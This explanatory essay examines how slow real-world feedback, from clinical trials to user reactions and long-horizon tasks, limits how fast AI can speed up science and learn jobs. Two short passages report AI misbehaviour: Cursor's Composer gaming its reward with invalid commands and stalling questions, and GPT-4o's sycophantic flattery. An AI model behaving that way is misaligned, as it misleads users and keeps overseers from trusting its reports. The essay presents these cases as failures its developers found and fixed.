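Much of the time a clinical trial takes is spent waiting. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 a year earlier, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Trials are also slow to start. The average time from an approved Phase III plan to the first patient's visit was 211 days in 2016–2021, compared with 163 days in the previous five years, according to CenterWatch's *Phase 3 trials significantly rising in complexity, says CSDD*.

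Sponsors can try to shorten these delays. RSM's *Clinical trial timelines in flux* (2026) reports that trials in China recruit two to five times faster than in the United States, mainly because patients are concentrated around well-equipped hospitals. It also describes a February 2026 plan by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask for one decisive trial by default instead of two.

But the patients still have to live through the period that the trial is about. Roughly, a trial lasts

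start-up + patients / (sites × recruits per site per month) + follow-up + analysis

Suppose a trial needs 1,500 patients and each site recruits one a month. Start-up takes seven months and the final analysis three.

| Sites | Recruitment | Total with a six-month outcome | Total with a five-year outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 months | 31 months | 85 months |
| 400 | 3.75 months | about 20 months | about 74 months |
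| 1,000 | 1.5 months | 17.5 months | 71.5 months |

Quadrupling the number of sites cuts the short trial by 36% and the long one by only 13%. With unlimited sites, the long trial would still take 70 months.

Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten the follow-up as well. If 2% of patients die each year and the trial needs 200 deaths, researchers can follow 2,000 people for five years or 10,000 for one. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their COVID-19 vaccine trial in the middle of the pandemic, and had 170 cases to compare within four months. However, a one-year trial would miss a reduction in deaths that begins in the third year of treatment, or liver damage that appears in the fourth, no matter how many people it enrolled.

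### Measurements that stand in for the outcome

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about, such as longer life. It is the only remedy in the table that shortens the wait for results when a disease progresses slowly.

The amount of HIV in the blood proved to be a reliable substitute for long-term outcomes in drug trials. Untreated HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS, but an effective drug lowers the level of virus within weeks. Trials in the 1990s showed that patients whose levels fell further were less likely to develop AIDS or die. The FDA then began to approve HIV drugs based on viral levels after 24 weeks, with full approval based on 48-week results.

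In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. They prescribed the drugs because survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

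Removing the virus removes the cause of the disease. The extra heartbeats, however, were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs that suppressed them could also make fatal rhythms more likely. This difference looks obvious now, but researchers found it only by running a trial that counted deaths.

A good surrogate saves a lot of time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs that receive accelerated approval, a US route that often relies on surrogates, complete development about three years sooner. But researchers have to wait for the real outcome at least once to learn whether the surrogate predicts it, and the surrogate can stop predicting it when a drug works in a new way.

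### Fifty to a hundred years in five to ten

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that AI could overcome much of this delay. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He expects even these to face limits, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, useful data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and physics rule out certain shortcuts. Some "irreducible" number of experiments must also be run in sequence, since each builds on the last.

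Amodei still predicts that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR.
2. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error.
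3. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.
4. Most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once and make them ten times as often.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. But the limits could loosen over a longer period. Better tests on cells might replace slow tests on animals, and simulations might predict more of what a drug will do in people. AI could also help reform the trial system.

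The third step is the weakest. Biologists could work out what CRISPR does only once they had enough virus genomes to compare with its DNA, so the 25 years were not just a failure of imagination, though they can look like one in hindsight. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* accepts the forecast as a goal but argues that reaching it would require much faster experiments and better data, even for research on single cells.

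Clinical trials are a bigger obstacle. If each drug takes ten years, a medicine that AI designed on the first day would only just reach patients by the end of Amodei's period, with no time for a second attempt. Amodei therefore needs development to take about a year, which he argues is realistic for drugs that work very well. The COVID-19 vaccines took nine months. Many trials are slow because they have to detect the small benefits of drugs that barely work.

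The statistics support Amodei on this point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recovery rates, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates. If a drug raises recovery from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560 people per group. If it raises recovery to 80%, 36 are enough. At 100 recruits a month, enrolment would take 31 months for the weak drug and less than one for the strong drug.

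Testing a drug's safety doesn't take fewer patients when the drug works well. Ruling out a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a case, and the same reasoning applies to a robot's rare failures. A strong effect shortens the follow-up only if it appears early.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei, in an interview, confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and most work on AI in biology aims to improve that figure, but improving it would not open trial sites at hospitals or find patients faster. This objection is slightly overstated, because a drug with a larger effect can be tested on fewer patients. The article's stronger argument is that AI needs rich data from people to design good drugs. Those data come from trials, so slow trials also slow the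 learning that is supposed to speed trials up.

### Drugs designed with AI, so far

The evidence since 2024 shows better odds in Phase I for AI-enabled drugs, but no gain in speed. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled drugs have completed Phase III to compare. The sample of AI-enabled drugs is small, and success rates across the whole industry didn't change.

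Phase I mostly tests safety, so AI may be getting better at designing molecules that people tolerate. Most of these programmes aimed a new molecule at a target in the body that biologists already knew. The advantage disappears in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works and so could show whether AI can choose better targets.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs), has completed a Phase II trial. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. In results published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and lung capacity is an early stand-in for survival. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a candidate drug, and more than three further years passed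 before it had the results of the 12-week test.

None of this refutes Amodei, because his 5 to 10 years begin only once the AI he imagines exists. Drugs that finished Phase I in 2025 also came from AI models built several years earlier. Because of the same delay, trials won't show how well 2026 models design drugs until around 2030.

### Can better choices save rounds?

A scientist who picks experiments well should need fewer of them. The A-Lab recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, for a total of 88 reactions. If a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate compounds as a failed one, the laboratory could skip it. This cut the number of recipes worth testing by up to 80%.

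How much time that saves depends on the equipment. Suppose a material has 40 possible recipes and the laboratory has one eight-sample furnace, which it can fill once a day. Testing every recipe takes five days, and testing the best fifth takes one. With five furnaces, the laboratory could test all 40 in a day, so choosing the best recipes would save money but no time. Choosing well would still save time if each result changed what was worth trying next. Some steps in the A-Lab's search ran in series. It first heated a new set of ingredients to 300 °C below the proposed temperature, then raised the temperature by 100 °C at a time, for up to four firings.

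Good first guesses may save more time than improving on them later. Recipes based on the published literature produced 30 of the A-Lab's 36 successes, and its own search added only six. GPT-5 proposed several of the ingredients behind the previous protein record before it had seen the paper describing them. Ranking its designs made no obvious difference, since costs still fell in the fourth and fifth rounds, when the researchers chose at random among the designs that passed the software's checks.

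Even a perfect first guess needs one round of testing to confirm it, and for some outcomes a single round is very long. Amodei expects AI-driven medicine to double the human lifespan. He considers a reliable measure of ageing perhaps the most important thing needed to get there, because researchers could then test treatments quickly. But he concedes in a footnote to the essay that people might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

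## How can a system learn from people, and from results that take years?

People, like cells, work at their own pace, which faster chips can't change. A model can write a 1,000-word answer in a few seconds, but a person needs over four minutes to read it, and longer if they stop to think or take a break. However, a model that serves millions of people can learn from all of them at once.

### Retraining several times a day

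Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described how it does this. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept the suggestion or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

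0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Each round of training needs fresh data from the latest version of the model, so Cursor has to release a version, watch what users do with it, and then update it. A round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so one round can draw on 25 to 33 million of them.

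The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and most of the gain came from leaving out the bad ones.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a test that gave different versions to different users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them on its own product. At five hours a round, 650 rounds would take four and a half months, compared with eight days for DeepSeek's 650 rounds on mathematics problems.

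The five-hour cycle works because most users react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as models take on longer jobs and users check on them only every few hours. Each piece of feedback would be more informative, though, because the user would be judging a finished result.

Composer also learned to score well without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to give one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

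### Quick approval can mislead

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

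A thumbs-up is a proxy reward, an early signal that stands in for the outcome that matters. If an AI system tells a user that their plan to quit a job is brilliant, the user can give a thumbs-up immediately but may not find out for a year whether the plan was any good.

Tests before the release had the same weakness. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the old version on Monday.

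According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which a user reposted on the company's forum, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. With that many users, it took only two days to expose a fault that the small test had missed, because people could recognise the flattery in a single conversation. Observing what a year of flattery does to a person would still take a year, however many users there were. In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

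### Can models stand in for people?

A simulated person can answer as fast as the chips can run the model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a model can imitate a particular individual. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for around two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would.

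*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the 2024 version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives more detail.

| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
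| Model given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts hardly improved the model's predictions. Given both the interview and survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers.

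Behaviour was harder to predict. In games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the extra information did not improve the predictions, and the simulated people chose the most profitable option more often than real people did. This is a serious weakness for training, because a system that deals with people needs to predict what they will do as well as what they think. A survey repeated after two weeks also can't show whether a simulation's answers would change over ten years as the real person's do.

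Simulated customers have a similar problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI agent serving them all. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the simulated customers were too easy to serve because they gave all the details at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

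Automatic scoring didn't solve the problem. The benchmark counts an attempt as successful if the final booking or order record matches the expected one. People said that 70.6% of the attempts it marked as failures had succeeded. They also said that a third of the attempts it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Role-playing customers may be more forgiving than people with their own money at stake, but a learner trained on that score would often pursue something its customers didn't want.

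Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate could shift by nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. They also compared the simulations with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least reliable for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

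An unrealistic simulator can still be useful for practice, as the robot simulators were, so the best test is to train an assistant on simulated users and then give it to real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 283 people. When an ordinary language model had played the user in training, people preferred the resulting assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had first learned from real users' messages, this rose to 58%. In a separate benchmark, larger simulators produced better assistants only if they had learned from real messages.

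*MIMESIS* (2026) also trained agents with a simulator built to imitate users. These agents scored an average of 29.5 across nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that had practised on GPT-5.5. The gain might be smaller with people, because all nine simulated users were models.

These results resemble those for robots. A limited amount of real data can support much more simulated practice, but practice with a simulator not fitted to real behaviour may teach nothing useful. Developers would also have to keep collecting conversations, because people change how they talk to AI systems as the systems improve.

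### Experience that copies can't gather

A thousand copies of an AI system can each spend an hour with a different client, but this doesn't teach them what happens in the thousandth hour with the same client. After ten years, a client may trust an adviser because of how the adviser behaved when an investment failed or a deadline slipped, and the adviser couldn't have shown all of that in the first month.

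Copies do have the advantage that they can share a reputation. Passengers board a plane without knowing the pilot, since they trust the airline's record. A client might likewise trust a new copy because the same model has served thousands of others well. Earlier copies still have to build that record in real time, and a major update could make it less relevant.

Some events are rare for everyone. The United States elects a president every four years, so a 32-year lifetime contains eight such elections, however many copies watch them. Copies could work on a thousand local campaigns at once, but the same recession or scandal would affect many of the results. If each result has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n results has variance

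σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand campaign results has a variance of about 0.101σ², no better than the average of ten independent results. Adding more campaigns from the same year barely reduces the variance, so the learner needs another election year or good records of past ones.

Markets create a further difficulty because they react to the learner. One copy of the system can buy an underpriced stock at close to the current price, but if ten thousand copies try to buy it, they push up the price and the bargain disappears. Past prices can't fully prepare the copies for this, because they don't include the effect of the copies' own orders. Competitors also need time to notice a new strategy and respond, so good results in the first month may be a poor guide to the second year.

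### Effective horizon length

Cotra's effective horizon length is the subjective time a learner must run, on average, before it gets one data point on whether it did better or worse. This is about a second or less for predicting the next word and at most a few minutes for a customer service call, but it could be years for running a company.

The horizon enters directly into Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for training:

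training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of data points the model needs.

Cotra applied this to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a network with 3 billion parameters that uses 1e11 FLOP per subjective second would need about 65 billion data points and 2e25 FLOP to train. Since each data point takes an hour of play, that is about 7 million years of experience. With a horizon of one second, the same number of data points would take about 2,000 years.

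The horizon is different from the feedback delay. Cotra noted that a learner may need to act only at the start and then wait for the result. A grower who spends an hour planting an apple tree and waits five years for fruit has a horizon of about an hour but a delay of five years. A model that spends a subjective year on a theorem has a very long horizon, but at a high enough speed-up it gets its answer in an hour. A long horizon therefore raises the cost of training, but it adds years to training only if the experience has to happen in real time.

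### Four ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra listed several ways for a model to learn a long task sooner, including imitation. A model can copy an adviser with thirty years' experience without waiting for results of its own, because the adviser has already seen which habits work. But the model needs a record of what the adviser did, and it may copy habits that worked only in the adviser's time.

People can also reward behaviour they expect to turn out well. Cotra compares this to small children brushing their teeth for their parents' approval years before they could notice any benefit. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an action. If judging an action takes a much smaller network than choosing one, a few human ratings may be enough to train the reward model, which can then score millions of attempts without anyone having to wait. It will also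 repeat the raters' mistakes, which can be systematic, as OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings show.

A third approach is to build long decisions out of short steps. People decide whether to sell a company by asking what it is worth, how many more customers it could win and how good the offer is. A model could learn such steps separately, run many of them in a row, and then learn to produce the final answer directly. AlphaZero learned chess this way. It searched through many possible continuations, then trained its network to choose the moves that ranked highest in the search.

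But the steps have to be very reliable. If each one is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Checking the steps along the way helps, but a model can't work out by reasoning alone how customers will respond to a product if nothing in its experience bears on the question.

Finally, skills from short tasks may transfer to long ones. Cotra thought a large enough model trained to do arithmetic on longer and longer numbers would learn the rules and could then handle numbers of any length. The long-term part of a task may also be simple, or matter less than it seems. OpenAI Five became a strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes, much shorter than a game, because its skill in fights made up for mediocre strategy.

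Some jobs divide into short episodes. Cotra's example is a venture capitalist, who spends much of the time judging one new company after another. A model could help with that even if it couldn't maintain professional relationships for years. But dividing a job this way shortens the tasks more than the wait for results. Judging a company might take a few hours, and finding out whether the judgement was right can take years.

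Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of preparation, and thought it more plausible that they would shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Predicting the result before it arrives

Reinforcement learning has a general tool for slow rewards, the value estimate. It predicts how much reward will follow from the present state, and a good estimate satisfies

V(state) = average of [reward now + V(next state)]

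If an action leads to a state with a higher estimated value than expected, the learner can reinforce the action at once. OpenAI Five used such estimates to learn from games still in progress.

Suppose half of all apple trees that are healthy after one year flower in their third year, and 80% of the flowering trees bear good fruit in their fifth. Good fruit counts as a reward of 1, and failure at any stage counts as 0. A flowering tree then has a value of 0.8, and a healthy one-year-old has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a new planting method raises the share of healthy one-year-olds from 60% to 90%, the expected reward per tree planted rises from 0.24 to 0.36. The grower can estimate this gain after one year instead of five.

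The grower can learn the values in less than five years. In an orchard with trees of every age, some grow through their first year while others go from flowering to fruit. No stage lasts more than two years, so two years of watching can cover every stage.

But the description of each state has to include everything that affects the future. If the new method produces trees that look healthy but have weak roots, the old estimate is wrong, and the grower may not find out until the trees fail to fruit. Surrogate endpoints in drug trials carry the same risk. Value estimates are therefore most reliable for small changes to a familiar process, and least reliable for the new strategies a powerful learner might find.

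### Fifteen minutes or four years

Most jobs combine skills that play out over different lengths of time. A manager has to phrase an email, run a meeting and plan for the next five years. Cotra was unsure how to average these lengths of time. One view is that practice on short tasks teaches nearly everything, so skills that play out over longer periods need very little extra data. Another is that at least 1% or so of the data must come from long tasks, which would then take up most of the resources needed for training.

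Cotra also worked out a compromise in which the number of data points shrinks steadily as tasks get longer. A share q of the data has a horizon of one second. A share q of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, a share q of what then remains has a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on up to 1e8 seconds. Whatever is left has a horizon of 1e9 seconds, about 32 years. The average horizon is

q × 1 + q(1 − q) × 10 + q(1 − q)² × 100 + … + q(1 − q)⁸ × 10⁸ + (1 − q)⁹ × 10⁹ seconds

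A high q means short skills transfer well, so the learner needs few long examples. Cotra gave the results for 0.2 and 0.8, and the other two rows come from the same formula.

| q | Share of data with a 32-year horizon | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

When q is 0.8, each step up makes the horizon ten times longer but leaves a fifth as many data points, so each term's contribution to the average is double the one before. The terms up to 1e8 seconds add up to 409 seconds and the last term adds 512, for a total of 921 seconds. When q is 0.2, each step up leaves four fifths as many data points, so the contribution grows eightfold. The last term is 134 million seconds, out of a total of 138 million.

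The computation required for training is proportional to the average horizon, so moving q from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the computation by about 150,000. But even at 0.8, where the average is only 15 minutes, one data point in two million lasts 32 years. If those data points have to happen in real time, training takes at least 32 years. Parallel copies could collect all of them during the same 32 years but couldn't finish sooner. At a speed-up of 1,000, each 32-year data point would take less than 12 days.

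### Do short tasks prepare a model for long ones?

Developers seldom publish how much of their training data comes from tasks of each length, so estimates of q have to be indirect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, then made 5.3 million attempts at mathematics problems that might take a person around 12 minutes each. If each token counts as one short data point, about one data point in three million was long. With a q of 0.8, about one in 125 would have had a horizon of 1,000 seconds or more. This is rough evidence that q is well above 0.8 for contest mathematics, although nobody has shown that the model needed all that text.

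Direct tests of transfer give less favourable results. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on four-step tasks. It learned to complete all of them, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Accumulated errors were only part of the cause, because even when the researchers supplied a correct history, the model chose the right action only half the time after the fourth step of a 16-step task.

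Training directly on the longer tasks changed this, even with only 100 tasks of eight steps or 50 of sixteen. Skills therefore don't have to transfer by themselves for q to be high, as long as a small amount of practice on long tasks is enough to adapt them.

*h1* (2025) had more success by lengthening the tasks gradually. It linked school mathematics problems into chains and trained a model on short chains before longer ones. The model also improved on harder problems that weren't built as chains, including those from the AIME contest. Mathematics may suit this method especially well, since the same few operations recur in problems of every length.

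Agents have struggled more. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) found that, in four kinds of work, performance collapsed as tasks grew longer and the best models often lost their lead over smaller ones. It suggests that bigger models or longer training examples alone are unlikely to fix this. Since then, METR's measured time horizons have risen from about 12 hours to about a work week. This progress could come from better transfer or from training on longer tasks, so it doesn't settle the value of q.

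A single q may not fit even one kind of work. Fithian found that difficulty plateaus for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which suggests that skills may transfer almost freely across some task lengths and poorly across others.

How easily someone can check the result also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks; its author had expected them to be about four times longer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes, and both problems arise when choosing a research direction.

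A work week is about 144,000 seconds, so these measurements reach only a little past the 100,000-second level of Cotra's mixture. The longer levels, from 12 days to 32 years, make up about 95% of the average horizon when q is 0.8 and nearly all of it when q is 0.2. The evidence for a high q is therefore strongest at the shorter levels, which affect the average least. Testing transfer to five-year projects would take five years, unless researchers can use records of old projects that show what would have happened if someone had made different choices.

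## How much delay do forecasters expect from these limits?

Forecasters can't wait five years for a test like that, so they have to estimate how much real-world experience future systems will need and how quickly developers can collect it. Cotra addressed this only briefly in her 2020 forecast, noting that its probabilities should be somewhat lower because suitable data and training environments might not be ready when the computation was. Later writers have examined the problem more closely, and those who expect the shortest delays usually assume that a much better learning algorithm will come first.

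### Practice in the world comes last

In 2021, Byrnes supposed that researchers had just discovered how the brain learns, and asked how long they would then take to build transformative AI. He allowed three to six years for turning the first rough code into fast, reliable software. He based this on the seven years between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, and GPT-2 in 2019. He thought training would "plausibly" add less than five years, by which he meant a probability above 25%.

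The estimate depends partly on how many full-length training runs developers need. Byrnes guessed one or two, along with many smaller experiments, because he believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once. Two runs in a row would take about nine months at his figure of 140 days each, or 2.4 years at the slower rate of the final AlphaStar.

Byrnes's estimate also depends on leaving practice with real objects until last, after books, videos and virtual worlds that developers can speed up. He considered a much worse case, in which the system could learn only by controlling a robot for tens of thousands of hours, and copies couldn't share what they learned. He thought this highly unlikely, and his estimate might hold even then, because a robot that works around the clock gets through 30,000 hours in 3.4 years. Training would exceed five years if the system needed 50,000 hours,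 or if the first attempt failed and the second had to start from scratch.

Byrnes supported leaving real practice until last by noting that people quickly learn to move around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world. A machine would have to go the other way, from virtual to real. V-JEPA 2 has since provided better evidence, because after learning from video it needed little robot data, although the tasks only involved moving cups and boxes.

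The 30 subjective years in this estimate produce something like a capable adult. An adult who starts work as a surgeon or a shop manager still has a lot to learn, and Byrnes didn't add any time for that.

### A better learner from inside the data centre

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) does include that time. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that current methods might need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It expects AI to remove this need before most jobs are automated, in roughly four steps:

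1. AI systems become about as useful as human researchers at AI research.
2. They improve AI software inside data centres, using a nearly fixed supply of chips. Each improvement helps with the next, so many years of progress fit into about one. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.
3. One result is a system that can learn from as little data as a person needs, or less.
4. AI companies then collect data on real jobs, and the new systems learn them.

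The third step could happen in several ways. Researchers might find a better way to train models from scratch, or improve how models learn within a session, which already takes far fewer examples than training does. AI might also turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice material, or discover a new approach. We know that learning from so little data is possible because people do it.

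Past progress gives less reason for confidence. Forethought is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Automated researchers could presumably continue that work, but it isn't the same as learning more from each example.

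A learner developed on digital tasks also has to work outside the computer. Forethought responds that a learning algorithm transfers much better than a trained network. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. People can understand string theory with a learning ability that evolved among hunters on the savanna.

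Unlike evolution, developers could also look for transfer deliberately. They might tune a method on programming and mathematics, then test how well it learns a video game, specialised accounting software or an awkward government computer system. They could also check it on a few real-world jobs.

Forethought does expect shortages of data to slow the explosion. Today's models understand current AI techniques because people have written millions of articles and programs that use them. No such material will exist for a technique that AI has just invented. And once AI surpasses human experts, it can't improve by copying their work, so it has to produce better examples itself.

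Suppose the first stage of the explosion takes six months and each later stage takes half as long as the one before, so the whole explosion takes a year. If these problems make every stage 50% longer, it would take 18 months, but progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. A shortage of computation seems to be the bigger risk, because some improvements work well only in larger training runs. Forethought considers it very plausible that this shortage could prevent the explosion altogether, in which case the fast learner in step 3 might take much longer to arrive.

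### Three hundred years in four months

To show how quickly the fourth step could go, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. It says they would provide 300 years of experience per job in four months.

A thousand people working full-time for four months would do 4,000 months of work, or 333 years, which is about eight 40-year careers. At 40 hours a week, each person would record about 690 hours, and the whole group would record 690,000 hours, equal to 79 years of continuous video. Forethought's figure is therefore right if it refers to working years, with a little time off.

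Collecting this much video looks feasible. Figure's app already receives that many hours every 16 days, although not from 1,000 people in one occupation. Covering 1,000 occupations would require a million people and 690 million hours of video. Collecting it would take 44 years at the app's current rate, but about five months at the hundredfold higher rate Figure is aiming for.

The recordings would still be only four months long. Together, a thousand managers could show every stage of a five-year project, and a learner could try to join the stages with value estimates, as the grower did with trees of different ages. This works only if the recordings include everything that affects the later stages. If a manager gave a client a discount because of a promise made two years earlier, the video might not show why.

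Forethought accepts that some skills are specific to one position. The AI would have to learn these by shadowing the person in that position, and a thousand cameras elsewhere wouldn't speed that up.

Employers may also refuse to share their data, since it often protects them from competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay an employer more for the data than it expects to earn by keeping it. They could also train a model that only that employer can use, though it would learn more slowly because it couldn't draw on other firms' data. Employees might object too, and legal disputes could take time. But once one company in a competitive industry has automated its work, the others will find it hard not to do the same. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year of the explosion. Schools, courts and many hospitals face much weaker competition,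 so a year may be too short for them.

### What a better learner would still lack

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argued nearly the opposite four months earlier. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI that improves in isolation to get much better at its own tests than at real work. Superintelligence in most fields would then require slow, expensive deployment throughout the economy. Reed doesn't say how many years this would take.

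The argument starts from the lack of records for most kinds of work. A programmer's work consists of text, and much of it is online. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and descriptions but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Reed compares learning from advice and descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Nobody has published a large archive of how people raised money for a company or negotiated with a militia, so even a learner that is a thousand times more efficient would have no such data to learn from.

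Forethought's point about transfer doesn't resolve this, because even an excellent algorithm for learning to negotiate needs some negotiations to learn from. The cameras are a better solution, and Reed admits in a footnote that AI companies could pay workers to wear them, or even build their own factories, but expects this to be slow and costly. So both sides think somebody has to collect the data, and they disagree mostly about how long that would take.

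The delay probably depends on how often the relevant event happens. If a young company raises money every 18 months, 1,000 founders would complete about 220 funding rounds in four months. Talks with a particular armed group may take place only a few times a year, no matter how many people wear cameras. But human negotiators also learn from few examples, so an AI that needs no more examples than a human might still be able to learn.

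Reed's argument about markets is stronger. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose to buy, and that information doesn't exist until they have chosen, so a simulator can't include it, however intelligent its designer. A better algorithm can learn more from each sale but still has to wait for sales to happen.

To illustrate this, Reed describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, only to find the plans useless within five minutes. The example is odd because copies of an AI system could practise the game against one another, as AlphaStar did with StarCraft, whereas a company can't practise against next year's customers.

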